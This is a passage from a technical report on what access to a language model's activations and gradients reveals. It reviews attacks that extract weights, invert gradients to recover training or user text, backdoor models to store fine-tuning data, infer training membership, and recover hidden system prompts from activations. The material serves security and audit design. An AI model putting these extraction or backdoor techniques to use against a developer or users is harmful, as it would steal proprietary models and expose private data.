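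With 16 Hessians, the alignment between the recovered and true directions averaged 0.919 for one nonlinearity and 0.940 for the other, across three separately trained models for each. An alignment of 0.92 still leaves an angle of about 23 degrees between the two directions. Better measurements would help only a little, since using exact second derivatives raised the alignment for one GELU model from 0.920 to 0.934.

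The directions are also only part of the FFN. Jagielski and colleagues point out that once someone knows the first layer of a two-layer network exactly, least squares gives the second. But Hasan and Vassilev did not yet have the rows' lengths or the biases, so they kept the recovered directions fixed and trained the rest of the FFN on 12,000 further input-output pairs. They then put the finished FFN into the original classifier, which made the same prediction as before on 92.8 per cent of images with GELU and 95.0 per cent with SiLU. Its accuracy fell by 1.24 and 0.57 percentage points respectively.

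This replaced only one of the classifier's four FFNs and left everything else unchanged, including the residual stream that carries information past the FFN, so high agreement is less impressive than it would be for a complete copy. An FFN trained on the same 20,193 replies without the recovered directions might also have reached high agreement. The alignment scores are better evidence that the attack recovers real weights.

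Hasan and Vassilev also tested two simple defences. Rounding the outputs to four decimal places cut the alignment for a GELU model to 0.33, and so did adding random noise of about the same size. But the attacker could respond by increasing the step size, h. The formula divides by h², so a larger step reduces the effect of noise, though it also makes the curvature estimate less accurate. Raising h from 0.01 to 0.3 brought the alignment back to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. Each new step size requires another 8,193 queries. Stronger noise might still work, but it would also make the outputs less useful to an honest auditor.

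At a width of 8,192, the formula gives about 134 million queries for one FFN. A modern data-centre GPU could probably compute them in under an hour, so the developer's main protection would be a limit on queries or data. At 16 bits per number, the replies would fill about 2.2 terabytes, over 3,600 times as much data as an attacker would need to record for least squares on the first matrix. An attacker who can see the FFN's longer list would therefore have no reason to use curvature.

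Three other differences make it doubtful that the attack would transfer to a large language model. Commercial models usually compute in 16-bit formats. In one common format, bfloat16, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, which is 78 times coarser than the rounding that Hasan and Vassilev tested. The attack would also have to find 28,672 directions instead of 128. Finally, many language models, including Llama, use FFNs with a third matrix, and the curvature of these FFNs mixes the rows of two matrices. Hasan and Vassilev leave that design to future work.

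### Attempts on whole networks

No published work appears to have rebuilt a large language model from its activations. Researchers have recovered complete networks, but only far smaller ones. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack on ReLU networks that are 16 units wide and have four or six hidden layers. The attack uses only the predicted labels and recovers nearly every unit, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of random inputs. Recovering a weight from labels alone is much harder than recovering it by least squares on visible activations, so the small size of these networks is a poor guide to what an auditor who can see activations could recover.

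Some attacks on small networks already depend on internal access. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its results "assisted extraction" because several stages of the extraction use hidden activations, gradients or the true weights of earlier layers.

Researchers have had little reason to try computing a large model's weights from its activations. Most people who can read every activation of a language model either work with open models, whose weights they can download, or are employed by the company that owns the model. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a developer could safely reveal the inputs and outputs of every weight matrix. The mathematics for recovering weights from that data is routine, and only the numerical details are in doubt. The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence that it is safe to reveal only the residual stream, because nobody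 has published a method that would recover a large model's weights from it, even with unlimited data.

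## What do gradients reveal about a model's parameters?

A single gradient reveals all the weights of a model with no hidden layers. If f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂, the gradient with respect to the input is (3, 5) everywhere, which gives the two weights. With hidden layers, the gradient changes from one input to another. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt et al., 2018) showed that these changes reveal the weights of a simple network. The paper studied saliency maps, which explain a model's decision by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered most. The most basic saliency map is the gradient with respect to the input.

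### Reading weights from jumps in the gradient

Their proof covers two-layer ReLU networks, such as

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

This network has two hidden units. The first is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive and adds 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) to the gradient. The second is on when x₁ − x₂ is positive and adds −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1). The gradient stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off.

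| Input | Units on (secret) | Gradient (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Both | (1, 3) |
| (0, 1) | First only | (2, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | Neither | (0, 0) |

Someone who sees only the gradients can find each unit's contribution by subtracting one gradient from another. From the input (−1, 0) to the input (0, 1), the gradient changes by (2, 2), which is the first unit's contribution. From (0, 1) to (1, 0), it changes by (−1, 1), which is the second unit's contribution.

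In a larger network, two inputs chosen at random usually differ in many units. Milli and colleagues' algorithm therefore draws a random line through the input space and looks for a stretch where the gradient changes. It keeps halving that stretch until only one unit is likely to have switched between the two ends. The difference between the gradients at those ends is that unit's weight vector, but its sign is unknown because the unit could have turned either on or off. After finding every unit this way, the algorithm compares ordinary outputs to determine the signs.

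With gradients, the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of inputs. A network with d inputs has about dh weights, and an ordinary output provides only one number, so an attacker without gradients needs on the order of dh queries. A gradient provides d numbers, which reduces the queries needed by a factor of about d.

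The proof assumes that the network has no biases and that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as hidden units. The feed-forward networks in Llama 3 70B have 28,672 hidden units and 8,192 inputs, so the proof wouldn't cover them even if they used ReLU.

For more realistic networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method that doesn't depend on the architecture. They trained a substitute model to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs, and compared it with one trained on outputs alone. They tested both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

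| Model copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The saving was smaller for more complex models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy by a factor of only 10. They helped very little in copying a VGG11 with a ResNet-18. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, a common way to make saliency maps clearer, made practically no difference to the attack.

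Gradients reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, but not the amount of data the attacker receives. The gradient for a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, one for each number in the image, while an ordinary reply contains ten class scores. An attacker who needs a tenth as many queries therefore receives about 30 times as much data. A developer who limits only the number of queries would underestimate how much gradients reveal, but an attack that uses gradients would reach a limit on data sooner than one that uses outputs.

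Copying a language model this way is harder because its input gradient is taken with respect to its own embeddings, and a student model with different embeddings has no comparable gradient. Image classifiers avoid this problem when they take the same pixels as input, since their gradients can then be compared entry by entry. The rival would also need the teacher's embedding table, which it could collect by submitting each token in the vocabulary once if the interface shows embeddings.

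### Gradients inside the network

Gradients inside a network can reveal more, because they involve individual weight matrices. Suppose a matrix W turns an activation x into y = Wx. To compute gradients, the server starts from the loss and works backwards through the network. When it reaches this matrix, it already has δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. It then computes

gradient with respect to W = δxᵀ

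gradient with respect to x: e = Wᵀδ.

The weight gradient is the outer product of δ and x, so each entry is one entry of δ multiplied by one entry of x. If x = (1, 2) and δ = (1, −1), its rows are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Both rows are multiples of x, so anyone who sees this gradient knows the activation x up to an unknown factor. If the layer has a bias, the gradient with respect to the bias is δ, which determines the factor.

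The weight gradient for one matrix reveals activations rather than the matrix itself. But an observer who has the activations on both sides of a matrix can solve for its weights by least squares. The gradient's structure can also expose the text that produced it.

This works for a single token. For a longer text, the server normally adds up the outer products for all the tokens. The sum for a 50-token prompt has a rank of at most 50, so it still reveals the subspace the activations occupy, but usually not the individual activations.

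The output projection matrix is an exception if the loss concerns only one next token, because only the final hidden state at that position contributes. In the earlier example with "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", the model's probabilities were 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the correct token is "Paris", δ is (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016). The weight gradient gives δ up to a scale factor, which the loss determines. An interface that returned the loss and this weight gradient would therefore reveal the full logprobs and the final hidden state.

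The other product, e = Wᵀδ, involves W directly. Take the secret matrix from the least-squares example, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and suppose an observer records two backward signals:

δ = (1, −1) gives e = (2, −2)

δ = (1, 1) gives e = (2, 4).

If the first column of W is (a, c), the first entries of e give a − c = 2 and a + c = 2, so a = 2 and c = 0. The second entries give the second column, (1, 3), in the same way.

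With backward signals, the observer needs as many independent values of δ as W has rows. This helps most with the last FFN matrix in each block of Llama 3 70B, where the observer would need 8,192 backward signals instead of activations from 28,672 token positions. The minimum amount of data is the same with either method.

An observer who can choose the loss can get more than one backward signal from a single prompt. For example, the gradients of the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" give two different signals from the same prompt. Limiting the number of prompts would therefore protect a developer even less against this observer than against one who reads activations. This is a good reason to treat custom loss functions as a separate permission, and Charnock and colleagues allow them only under white-box access.

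An observer who can choose the loss can read the output projection matrix directly from gradients. The gradient of one token's logit with respect to the final hidden state is exactly that token's row of the matrix. For LLaMA 7B, 32,000 such gradients, one for each token in the vocabulary, would give the whole matrix. With only logits, an observer can recover it only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

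To recover an inner matrix this way, the observer needs the gradients on both sides of it. Many audit techniques don't require that access. For example, a latent-space attack can use gradients with respect to the residual stream between blocks. Each of these gradients has passed through a whole block, so it combines the effects of several matrices, attention and a nonlinearity. It shows how the block responds to small changes, which could help train a substitute block, but it doesn't give linear equations for any one matrix.

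Split federated learning already gives outsiders gradients from inside a network. Participants run the first layers on their own data, while a server runs the rest and sends back the gradient at the split. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) considers whether participants could steal the server's layers. A single gradient reveals a single linear layer. For a two-layer ReLU network, however, the paper concludes that gradients leave the signs of the weights unknown, and that finding them requires predictions, which participants don't receive. Its proposed attacks therefore train substitutes for the server's layers instead of solving for the weights.

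That conclusion seems too strong for the networks in Milli and colleagues' proof. In the example above, the gradient at (−1, 0) is zero. This is possible only if both units are off there, which determines both signs. The same reasoning works whenever the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. It wouldn't extend to the deeper networks that servers usually run, so training a substitute was still sensible.

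### Imitating gradients with ordinary outputs

An attacker without gradient access can estimate gradients from outputs. In the two-unit example, f(1, 0) = 1, f(1.001, 0) = 1.001 and f(1, 0.001) = 1.003. Dividing each increase by 0.001 gives (1, 3), the true gradient. This takes one query for the starting point and one for each of the d inputs, so the output-only version of Milli and colleagues' algorithm needs about d times as many queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) puts attacks that use estimated gradients in the same class as attacks that use real ones.

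Jagielski and colleagues used estimated gradients to recover two-layer networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovered deeper networks by treating extraction as codebreaking. Like many ciphers, a neural network alternates secret linear steps with known nonlinear ones. The attacker finds the inputs at which a hidden unit switches and measures how the slope of the output changes there. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way. The method used a hundredth as many queries as earlier work and produced copies that were about a million times more precise.

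Working out the signs took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a much faster method.

Later attacks use only the predicted label. The attacker can't measure a slope from a label, but can find the boundary between two labels. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a hidden unit switches on or off, so the attacker can look for these bends instead of jumps in the gradient. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such attack. The number of queries it needs roughly doubles with every neuron in the network.

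Carlini and others presented a polynomial-time version at Eurocrypt 2025. In their tests on trained networks, however, they calculated the directions of the boundaries from the networks' real weights and read the internal states to see when units switched. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) runs every stage on trained networks using only labels.

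| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Exact outputs | 100,480 parameters, 128 hidden units |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction*, 2023 | Exact outputs | About 1.2 million weights, 8 hidden layers of 256 units |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | About 100,000 parameters |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, 2026 | Labels | 6 hidden layers of 16 units |

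The parameter counts make some of these networks look more complex than they are. The 2020 count is 784 inputs times 128 hidden units, plus one output weight per unit, so nearly all the parameters connect the input to a single hidden layer. The 2023 network is much deeper, but accounts of the attack on it differ. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) describes the attack as a demonstrated extraction, while the 2026 paper on label-only attacks dates the first end-to-end extraction of trained networks from exact outputs to Eurocrypt 2026.

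The assisted attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* gives some idea of how much internal access can help. Its software uses gradients, activations, true weights and the gap between the logits of competing classes. When the researchers withheld this gap in a test on a small ReLU network, the software accepted 24 of 256 weight directions, down from 142.

Even with this extra information, the copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 per cent of labels, though they did better than ordinary distillation. *Extraction meets Distillation* is a poor guide to what an auditor could do with gradients, because its method was designed for labels and uses the extra information only to help with particular steps, not to solve for the weights directly.

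### Smooth and gated networks

The attacks in the table depend on the sharp bend in ReLU, where a unit suddenly switches on or off. The 2023 attack does not work on smooth activation functions, because they have no such bend. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack that recovers weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and several other functions.

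Their attack applies to networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a function applied to each number separately. It doesn't cover feed-forward networks like Llama's, which apply SiLU to one of their two long lists, the gate, before multiplying the lists together. Shi and Fu tackled this gated design by combining curvature estimates with a trick that separates the two lists.

The attacker queries the network at x and at −x. Suppose that for some input x a hidden unit has a gate value of 2 and a second value of 3. Its output is SiLU(2) × 3, or about 5.285. At −x both values change sign, so the output is SiLU(−2) × −3, or about 0.715. Half the sum of these outputs is 3, and half the difference is about 2.285. If the unit's gate weights had the opposite signs, half the sum would be −3, but half the difference would still be 2.285. The attacker can therefore fit most of the unit's weights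 from the difference without knowing the sign of the gate weights, and then use the sum to determine it.

The researchers applied the attack to feed-forward networks that they had removed from real language models and ran separately. They recovered six layers of a Qwen model with all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. The typical error in the copies' outputs was below one part in 100,000. For a Llama layer, they restricted the input to 256 coordinates and recovered the gate directions of all 8,192 hidden units. They also attacked a Gemma layer with all 1,152 inputs and outputs.

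These results relied on 64-bit arithmetic. In four tests with the less precise formats that models normally use, the typical error was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no run reproduced every stored weight. A rival might not need every weight to be exact, but errors of a few per cent in each layer could add up over dozens of layers.

Shi and Fu could choose a layer's input and read its output, which a customer who sends text and receives scores cannot do. Shi and Fu say that working out a layer's responses from a model's final outputs is an unsolved problem. An auditing interface with write access could remove that obstacle by providing those responses directly.

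With gradient access, this attack would also need fewer queries. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, so an attacker who can read gradients has to measure one set of changes instead of two. At a width of 1,024, Shi and Fu's basic method takes about 4.2 million queries to measure the curvature at one point. With gradients, 2,048 queries would be enough for one output or one mixture of outputs. An ordinary query covers all the outputs at once, so the advantage of gradients shrinks as the attacker measures more outputs. Hasan and Vassilev's curvature attack would need fewer queries for the same reason.

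### Why this has not worked on large language models

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov said in a talk that their 2020 attack was limited to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, running in 64-bit arithmetic with fully precise inputs and outputs. Large language models meet none of these conditions. Access to gradients at the embeddings would remove some of these obstacles, but not the hardest ones.

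An attacker can't make small changes to a prompt because its tokens are discrete, but doesn't need to if the server returns the gradient at the embeddings. However, Milli and colleagues' algorithm also has to search along a line for a place where the gradient jumps. Read access provides gradients only at the embeddings of real tokens, which are scattered points, so the attacker needs write access to the embeddings to search between them.

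**Limited precision** matters less when the server returns gradients than when an attacker estimates them from outputs. If the attacker changes an input by 0.001, an output just above 1 in bfloat16 will usually either stay the same or jump by 0.0078, so the estimated slope is either 0 or 7.8. Rounding also causes errors in gradients the server computes, but the attacker doesn't divide those errors by a small step.

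Rounding would still make it hard to isolate one hidden unit. Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million units in its feed-forward networks, and one unit's contribution could easily disappear in the rounding errors of the whole gradient. Its units also use SiLU, which is smooth, so the gradient has no jumps to find.

**Attention and normalisation** remain obstacles. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that cryptanalytic attacks at the time could not handle networks that are not fully connected. It got around this by using a side channel (information that leaks from the hardware) to split networks on a microcontroller into linear parts. The 2023 attack does cover convolutional networks, because they are mathematically a special kind of fully connected network. Attention does not fit that description, because the weights it uses to combine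 tokens depend on the tokens themselves. A one-token prompt simplifies attention, since the token can attend only to itself, but the normalisation steps and gated feed-forward networks remain.

**Depth** is probably the most serious obstacle. A gradient at the embeddings has passed through every block, so it combines the effects of all the model's matrices. The attacks on ReLU networks recover one layer at a time, but any error in an early layer affects the calculations for the next. The software in *Extraction meets Distillation* avoids these errors by using the true weights of the earlier layers, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Gradients from inside the network would help much more, because they would let an attacker work on each block separately.

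Earlier attacks also required knowing the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, both from September 2026, address attacks that don't. An auditor who can read activations can usually work out the architecture by counting them.

An auditor could collect enough data for the attack. Llama 3 70B has about 70.6 billion parameters, and the gradient at one token's embedding contains 8,192 numbers, so about 8.6 million of these gradients would contain as many numbers as the model has parameters. An auditor who ran 1,000 gradient-guided searches for harmful prompts, each with 500 steps and 20 tokens, would receive 10 million gradients.

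Nobody appears to have published a way to recover the weights from those numbers. A rival could still train a substitute model to match them, as Milli and colleagues did with image classifiers, but nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how much this would help with a large language model.

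## Can gradients and activations expose training data or user prompts?

A gradient or an activation depends on the text a model is processing as well as on its weights, so someone who reads it may be able to work out the text. An auditor who sends a prompt and reads the resulting gradient can recover little except that prompt. But if the server computed the gradient on a training batch or a customer's documents, the same calculation exposes text the auditor was never meant to see. Text the model memorised in training is a separate problem, because it is stored in the weights and an auditor's own prompts can bring it out.

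### Gradient inversion

Since each row of a layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the input x, and the bias gradient gives the factor, one division returns the input:

x = (row i of the weight gradient) / (entry i of the bias gradient).

An attacker can recover the input to a fully connected layer by dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient. If the row is (−0.4, −0.8) and the entry is −0.4, the input was (1, 2). This works for any input as long as at least one entry of the bias gradient is not zero. *R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) credits the result to a 2017 paper by Aono and colleagues.

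The division fails for a batch of several inputs because the server adds their gradients together. *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a 2019 paper by Zhu, Liu and Han, replaced the division with a search. The attacker starts from random data, computes the gradient this data would produce, and adjusts the data until its gradient matches the observed one. According to Eltaras and colleagues, this method reconstructed up to eight small images at a time, but only on simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to batches of 100 small images by using a better measure of how well two gradients match.

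Text is harder to recover this way because the search adjusts embeddings, which can take any value, and the attacker must then replace each one with the nearest real token. LAMP, a 2022 attack, alternates this search with random changes to the tokens and uses a separate language model to favour plausible text. On GPT-2 it recovered about 73 per cent of the words in single short sentences, but only 9 per cent in batches of eight.

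*DAGER* (2024) exploits the fixed vocabulary. In the first layer, the activations are token embeddings, so the attacker can check whether each token's embedding lies in the subspace that the summed gradient reveals.

Suppose a model has a width of three, and its embeddings are (1, 0, 1) for "Paris", (0, 1, 1) for "Lyon" and (1, 1, 0) for "the". If a batch contains only "Paris" and "Lyon", every column of the first layer's query gradient is a weighted sum of those two embeddings, such as (2, 1, 3) or (1, −1, 0). In both columns, the third entry is the sum of the first two. The embeddings of "Paris" and "Lyon" fit this pattern but the embedding of "the" does not, so "the" was not in the batch.

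The attacker then puts the tokens in order using the gradient from the second layer. In a GPT-style model, the vector entering that layer at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker can build each text one token at a time, keeping only the continuations whose vectors fit the second layer's subspace.

The test works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's width. Otherwise, the mixtures fill the whole space and every token passes. Wider models are therefore more vulnerable. With batches of 128 short texts, *DAGER* recovered at least 98 per cent of the words from LLaMA-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, but only 0 to 30 per cent from the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768.

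*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) went beyond this limit. Its attack collects likely tokens, assembles them into candidate texts, and picks the small set of candidates whose combined gradients best match the observed gradient. It was tested on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, so a batch of 16 could contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J 6B's width of 4,096.

| Attack | Model | Texts | Batch size | Score (out of 100) |
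|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | GPT-2 | Short sentences | 1 | 73.3 |
| LAMP | GPT-2 | Short sentences | 8 | 8.9 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | Short sentences | 8 | 100.0 |
| *DAGER* | LLaMA-2 7B | Short sentences | 128 | 99.5 |
| *DAGER*, rerun by Li and Li | GPT-J 6B | Film reviews | 16 | 31.6 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J 6B | Film reviews | 16 | 76.4 |

The scores for short sentences count matching words, while those for film reviews also reflect word order. Li and Li report that they could still recover meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, though less accurately.

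Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, does not prevent these attacks. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering 98 to 100 per cent of tokens from LoRA gradients at a batch size of 8, and 42 to 52 per cent at a batch size of 64.

### Whose text is at risk

Researchers developed gradient inversion attacks for federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each organisation computes a gradient on its own records and sends only that to a central server. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual attacker as one who intercepts a participant's gradients and knows the model's architecture and weights. If the attack succeeds, the server or an eavesdropper gets patient records that were supposed to stay in the hospital.

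An auditor is usually in the opposite position, knowing the text but not the weights. An auditor who uses gradients to search for harmful prompts, or fine-tunes a model on their own test data, gains nothing by inverting those gradients. The high recovery rates in the table are therefore no reason to refuse this kind of access. One exception is text that the developer adds to the auditor's prompt, such as a hidden system prompt, because a weight gradient computed on the combined text would contain information about both parts.

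If auditors inspect training itself, a gradient from a training batch could reveal private documents in the batch or show which books and websites the developer used. The size of the batch gives some protection. Developers train large models on batches of millions of tokens, whereas Li and Li's largest batches contained at most about 65,000. But developers split each batch across many processors, which each compute a gradient on a small part of it before adding the results together. A log of these partial gradients would reveal much more than the total. Developers also commonly log the gradient's overall size to monitor training, but this is only one number per step, which is too little to recover text from.

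Fine-tuning on customers' data carries more risk because the batches are smaller. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by the gradient multiplied by a constant, so an attacker with copies of the model saved before and after a step can calculate the gradient. *DAGER* recovered 95 per cent of the words in a batch of 16 short texts from the total change in GPT-2's weights after ten passes over the batch. Commercial fine-tuning usually runs for many more steps and rescales each weight's gradient separately, which should make recovery harder. Still, a developer has good reason to deny auditors access to gradients and successive checkpoints of customers' models, since the customers may have uploaded medical notes or contracts.

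### Models built to store data

An attacker who can tamper with a model before someone else fine-tunes it doesn't need to see any gradients. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to make the model store its fine-tuning data in its own weights. The attacker adds hidden units that compute

max(0, w·x + b),

with w and b set so that each unit responds to very few inputs. When an input x finally activates a unit, the training step subtracts ηg·x from w and ηg from b, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at that unit. The attacker later compares the fine-tuned weights with the originals and divides the change in w by the change in b. The result is x, by the same division as before.

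Later training steps would normally overwrite the stored input. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed the units so that a large positive g permanently switches them off. This works if the model misclassifies the captured input, which the design makes very likely when there are many classes.

They put 64 of these units into a small image classifier, and most of the images they recovered were almost indistinguishable from the originals. They also recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from larger models, including BERT. For simple models, an attacker who could only query the finished model could recover whole training inputs using model extraction methods.

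The risk is to people who download a model from an untrusted source, fine-tune it on private data and then share the result. An audit would create the same risk only if auditors could alter weights that a customer later fine-tuned. Giving auditors a separate copy of the model avoids this.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest test uses the loss, which tends to be lower on texts the model was trained on than on new ones. For a closed model, the results could reveal the make-up of the training set, or help an author argue that a developer used a book without permission.

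A low loss on a text is weak evidence that the model trained on it, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. Stronger tests compare the model with shadow models, which the tester trains on similar data with and without the text in question. In an example from *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), a test of a small image classifier using seven shadow models reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.61. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Almost no one could afford to train seven shadow models of a commercial language model.

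Membership inference tests on language models have often done little better than guessing, according to studies reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025). Some earlier successes came from flawed comparisons. For example, if the training texts are all older than the texts they are compared with, a simple classifier can separate the two groups by vocabulary without using the model. Attacks that use shadow models have worked on language models with up to a billion parameters, but less well when the model saw each text only once, as is common in pre-training.

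The most useful increase in access is from text alone to text with scores. Someone with complete logits can calculate the model's loss on any text. Customers of APIs that return no scores have to find indirect signs that a text was in the training data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) addresses this situation.

Evidence is mixed on whether gradients add much to confidence scores in identifying training data. Training pushes the gradient towards zero on the examples it uses, so a small gradient suggests that the model has seen the text. *ImpMIA* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by Nasr and colleagues that the gradient's size is the most informative signal for someone with full internal access. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) found that using the gradient's size raised the overall AUC but did not improve on the model's confidence scores at very low false-positive rates.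 Evidence for a copyright claim would need a false-positive rate that low.

*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) reports the best result for gradients on a language model. A classifier trained on the sizes of gradients at different layers reached an AUC above 0.7, well ahead of every test that used only outputs. But the classifier learned from 10,000 sequences known to be in the training data and 10,000 from outside it. Someone auditing a closed model would have to get such examples from the developer or guess which public texts the developer used. Even then, at an AUC of 0.7, a new text would outscore a training text almost three times in ten. The method is therefore more useful for estimating what share of a large collection the developer used than for proving that the developer used a particular book.

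### Extracting memorised text

Extraction makes a model output memorised text. This threatens personal data and copyright more directly, because the attacker obtains the text itself. Extraction doesn't require internal access. Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT through text alone, using prompts that made the model repeat a word until it stopped behaving like an assistant.

Logprobs help an attacker choose between several continuations. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations for each. The continuation to which the model gave the highest probability matched the next 50 tokens exactly in up to 51 per cent of cases. The passages came from a public extraction challenge, so this figure does not estimate how much of its training data the model had memorised. Ranking the continuations with more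 elaborate membership tests instead of plain probability improved the results only marginally, if at all.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) studied how the risk changes with the number of token scores an API returns, assuming the attacker can also adjust how the server samples tokens. If the next token in a memorised passage is the model's third choice, with a probability of 0.05, the attacker could restrict sampling to the top three tokens and raise the temperature until all three are about equally likely. This increases the chance of the right token to about 1 in 3. For a token of rank r, the best possible chance is 1/r, and multiplying these chances along the passage gives an upper limit on the chance of extracting all of it.

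Their calculation gives the attacker this advantage only for the top m tokens, where m is the number of scores the API returns. For other tokens, it uses the model's ordinary probability. They applied the calculation to passages from books and counted a passage as extractable if an attacker could expect to obtain it within about 4 billion attempts.

| Model and interface | Passages extractable |
|---|---|
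| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% |
| Version trained to follow instructions and avoid verbatim copying | 0.4% |
| The same version, with API limits | 0.03% |

The API limits cut the share by a factor of about 13, and the extra training cut it by a factor of 50. These figures describe a worst case in which the attacker already knows the rank of every correct token. A real attacker looking for unknown text would not know this. Liu and colleagues also used only open models, so their results don't show how much text anyone could extract from a commercial API.

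Full logits are more useful to someone who already has the text. Liu and colleagues describe a method that runs a document through the model once and reads the rank of every token. If 50 tokens in a row rank first, the model would reproduce that passage when given the text before it. An auditor could check a library of books this way much faster than by generating a continuation from every possible starting point. Copyright holders would value the results, and a developer might well see them as a legal risk. However, Liu and colleagues found that models could reproduce some passages that were not in their training data, so a match does not prove that the developer copied a particular source.

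### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations expose the text of the current conversation far more reliably than they expose training data. A proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) implies that, under certain conditions, two different prompts never produce the same hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that exact hidden states could therefore have come from only one text, and that the remaining difficulty is finding it efficiently.

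Recovering a user's prompt from activations is plausible because activations can hold far more information than is needed to identify the prompt's tokens. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits. Llama 3 70B's residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

An attacker with the activation vector at every position can recover the prompt one token at a time, because each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker tries different first tokens until one produces the observed first vector, keeps that token, then repeats this for the next position. A 1,000-token prompt takes at most about 128 million tests, and trying likely tokens first would avoid most of them. Each test requires running the model, which an auditor could do without the weights, through the same interface that returns the activations.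 Someone who sees only the last token's vector has a much harder task, because they can't check the earlier tokens separately.

Another approach is to train a second model to turn activations back into text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested this on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method worked best on short prompts similar to the second model's training data, and accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. A token-by-token search doesn't share this limit because it needs no training examples. But the proof concerns exact activations, and rounding, added noise or averaging over many tokens could make different prompts impossible to tell apart.

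If auditors read activations from live traffic, for example to test a misuse detector, the developer should treat those activations as copies of the customers' conversations. Deleting the text but keeping the activations would not anonymize the data. The conversations may contain names, health problems or company secrets, and the customers may never have agreed to let an outside auditor read them. A single misuse score for each conversation would reveal far less, because it holds too little information to encode the text.

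Auditors who use only their own prompts avoid this privacy problem, but their sessions may still contain text that the developer hides, such as system prompts and reasoning traces. The model processes this text as ordinary tokens, so an auditor could recover it with the same search if the interface returns activations at those positions.

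## Which model assets are commercially sensitive, and which can each kind of access reach?

A rival could start selling a stolen model within days, but learning only the model's width would save the rival very little. Developers often call both the model and its width "intellectual property", although the two differ in value and in how quickly they lose it.

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has published two studies of these assets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to the techniques developers use to build models. Both studies concern spies, hackers and disloyal employees, but an asset's value to a rival doesn't depend on who leaked it.

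### Weights

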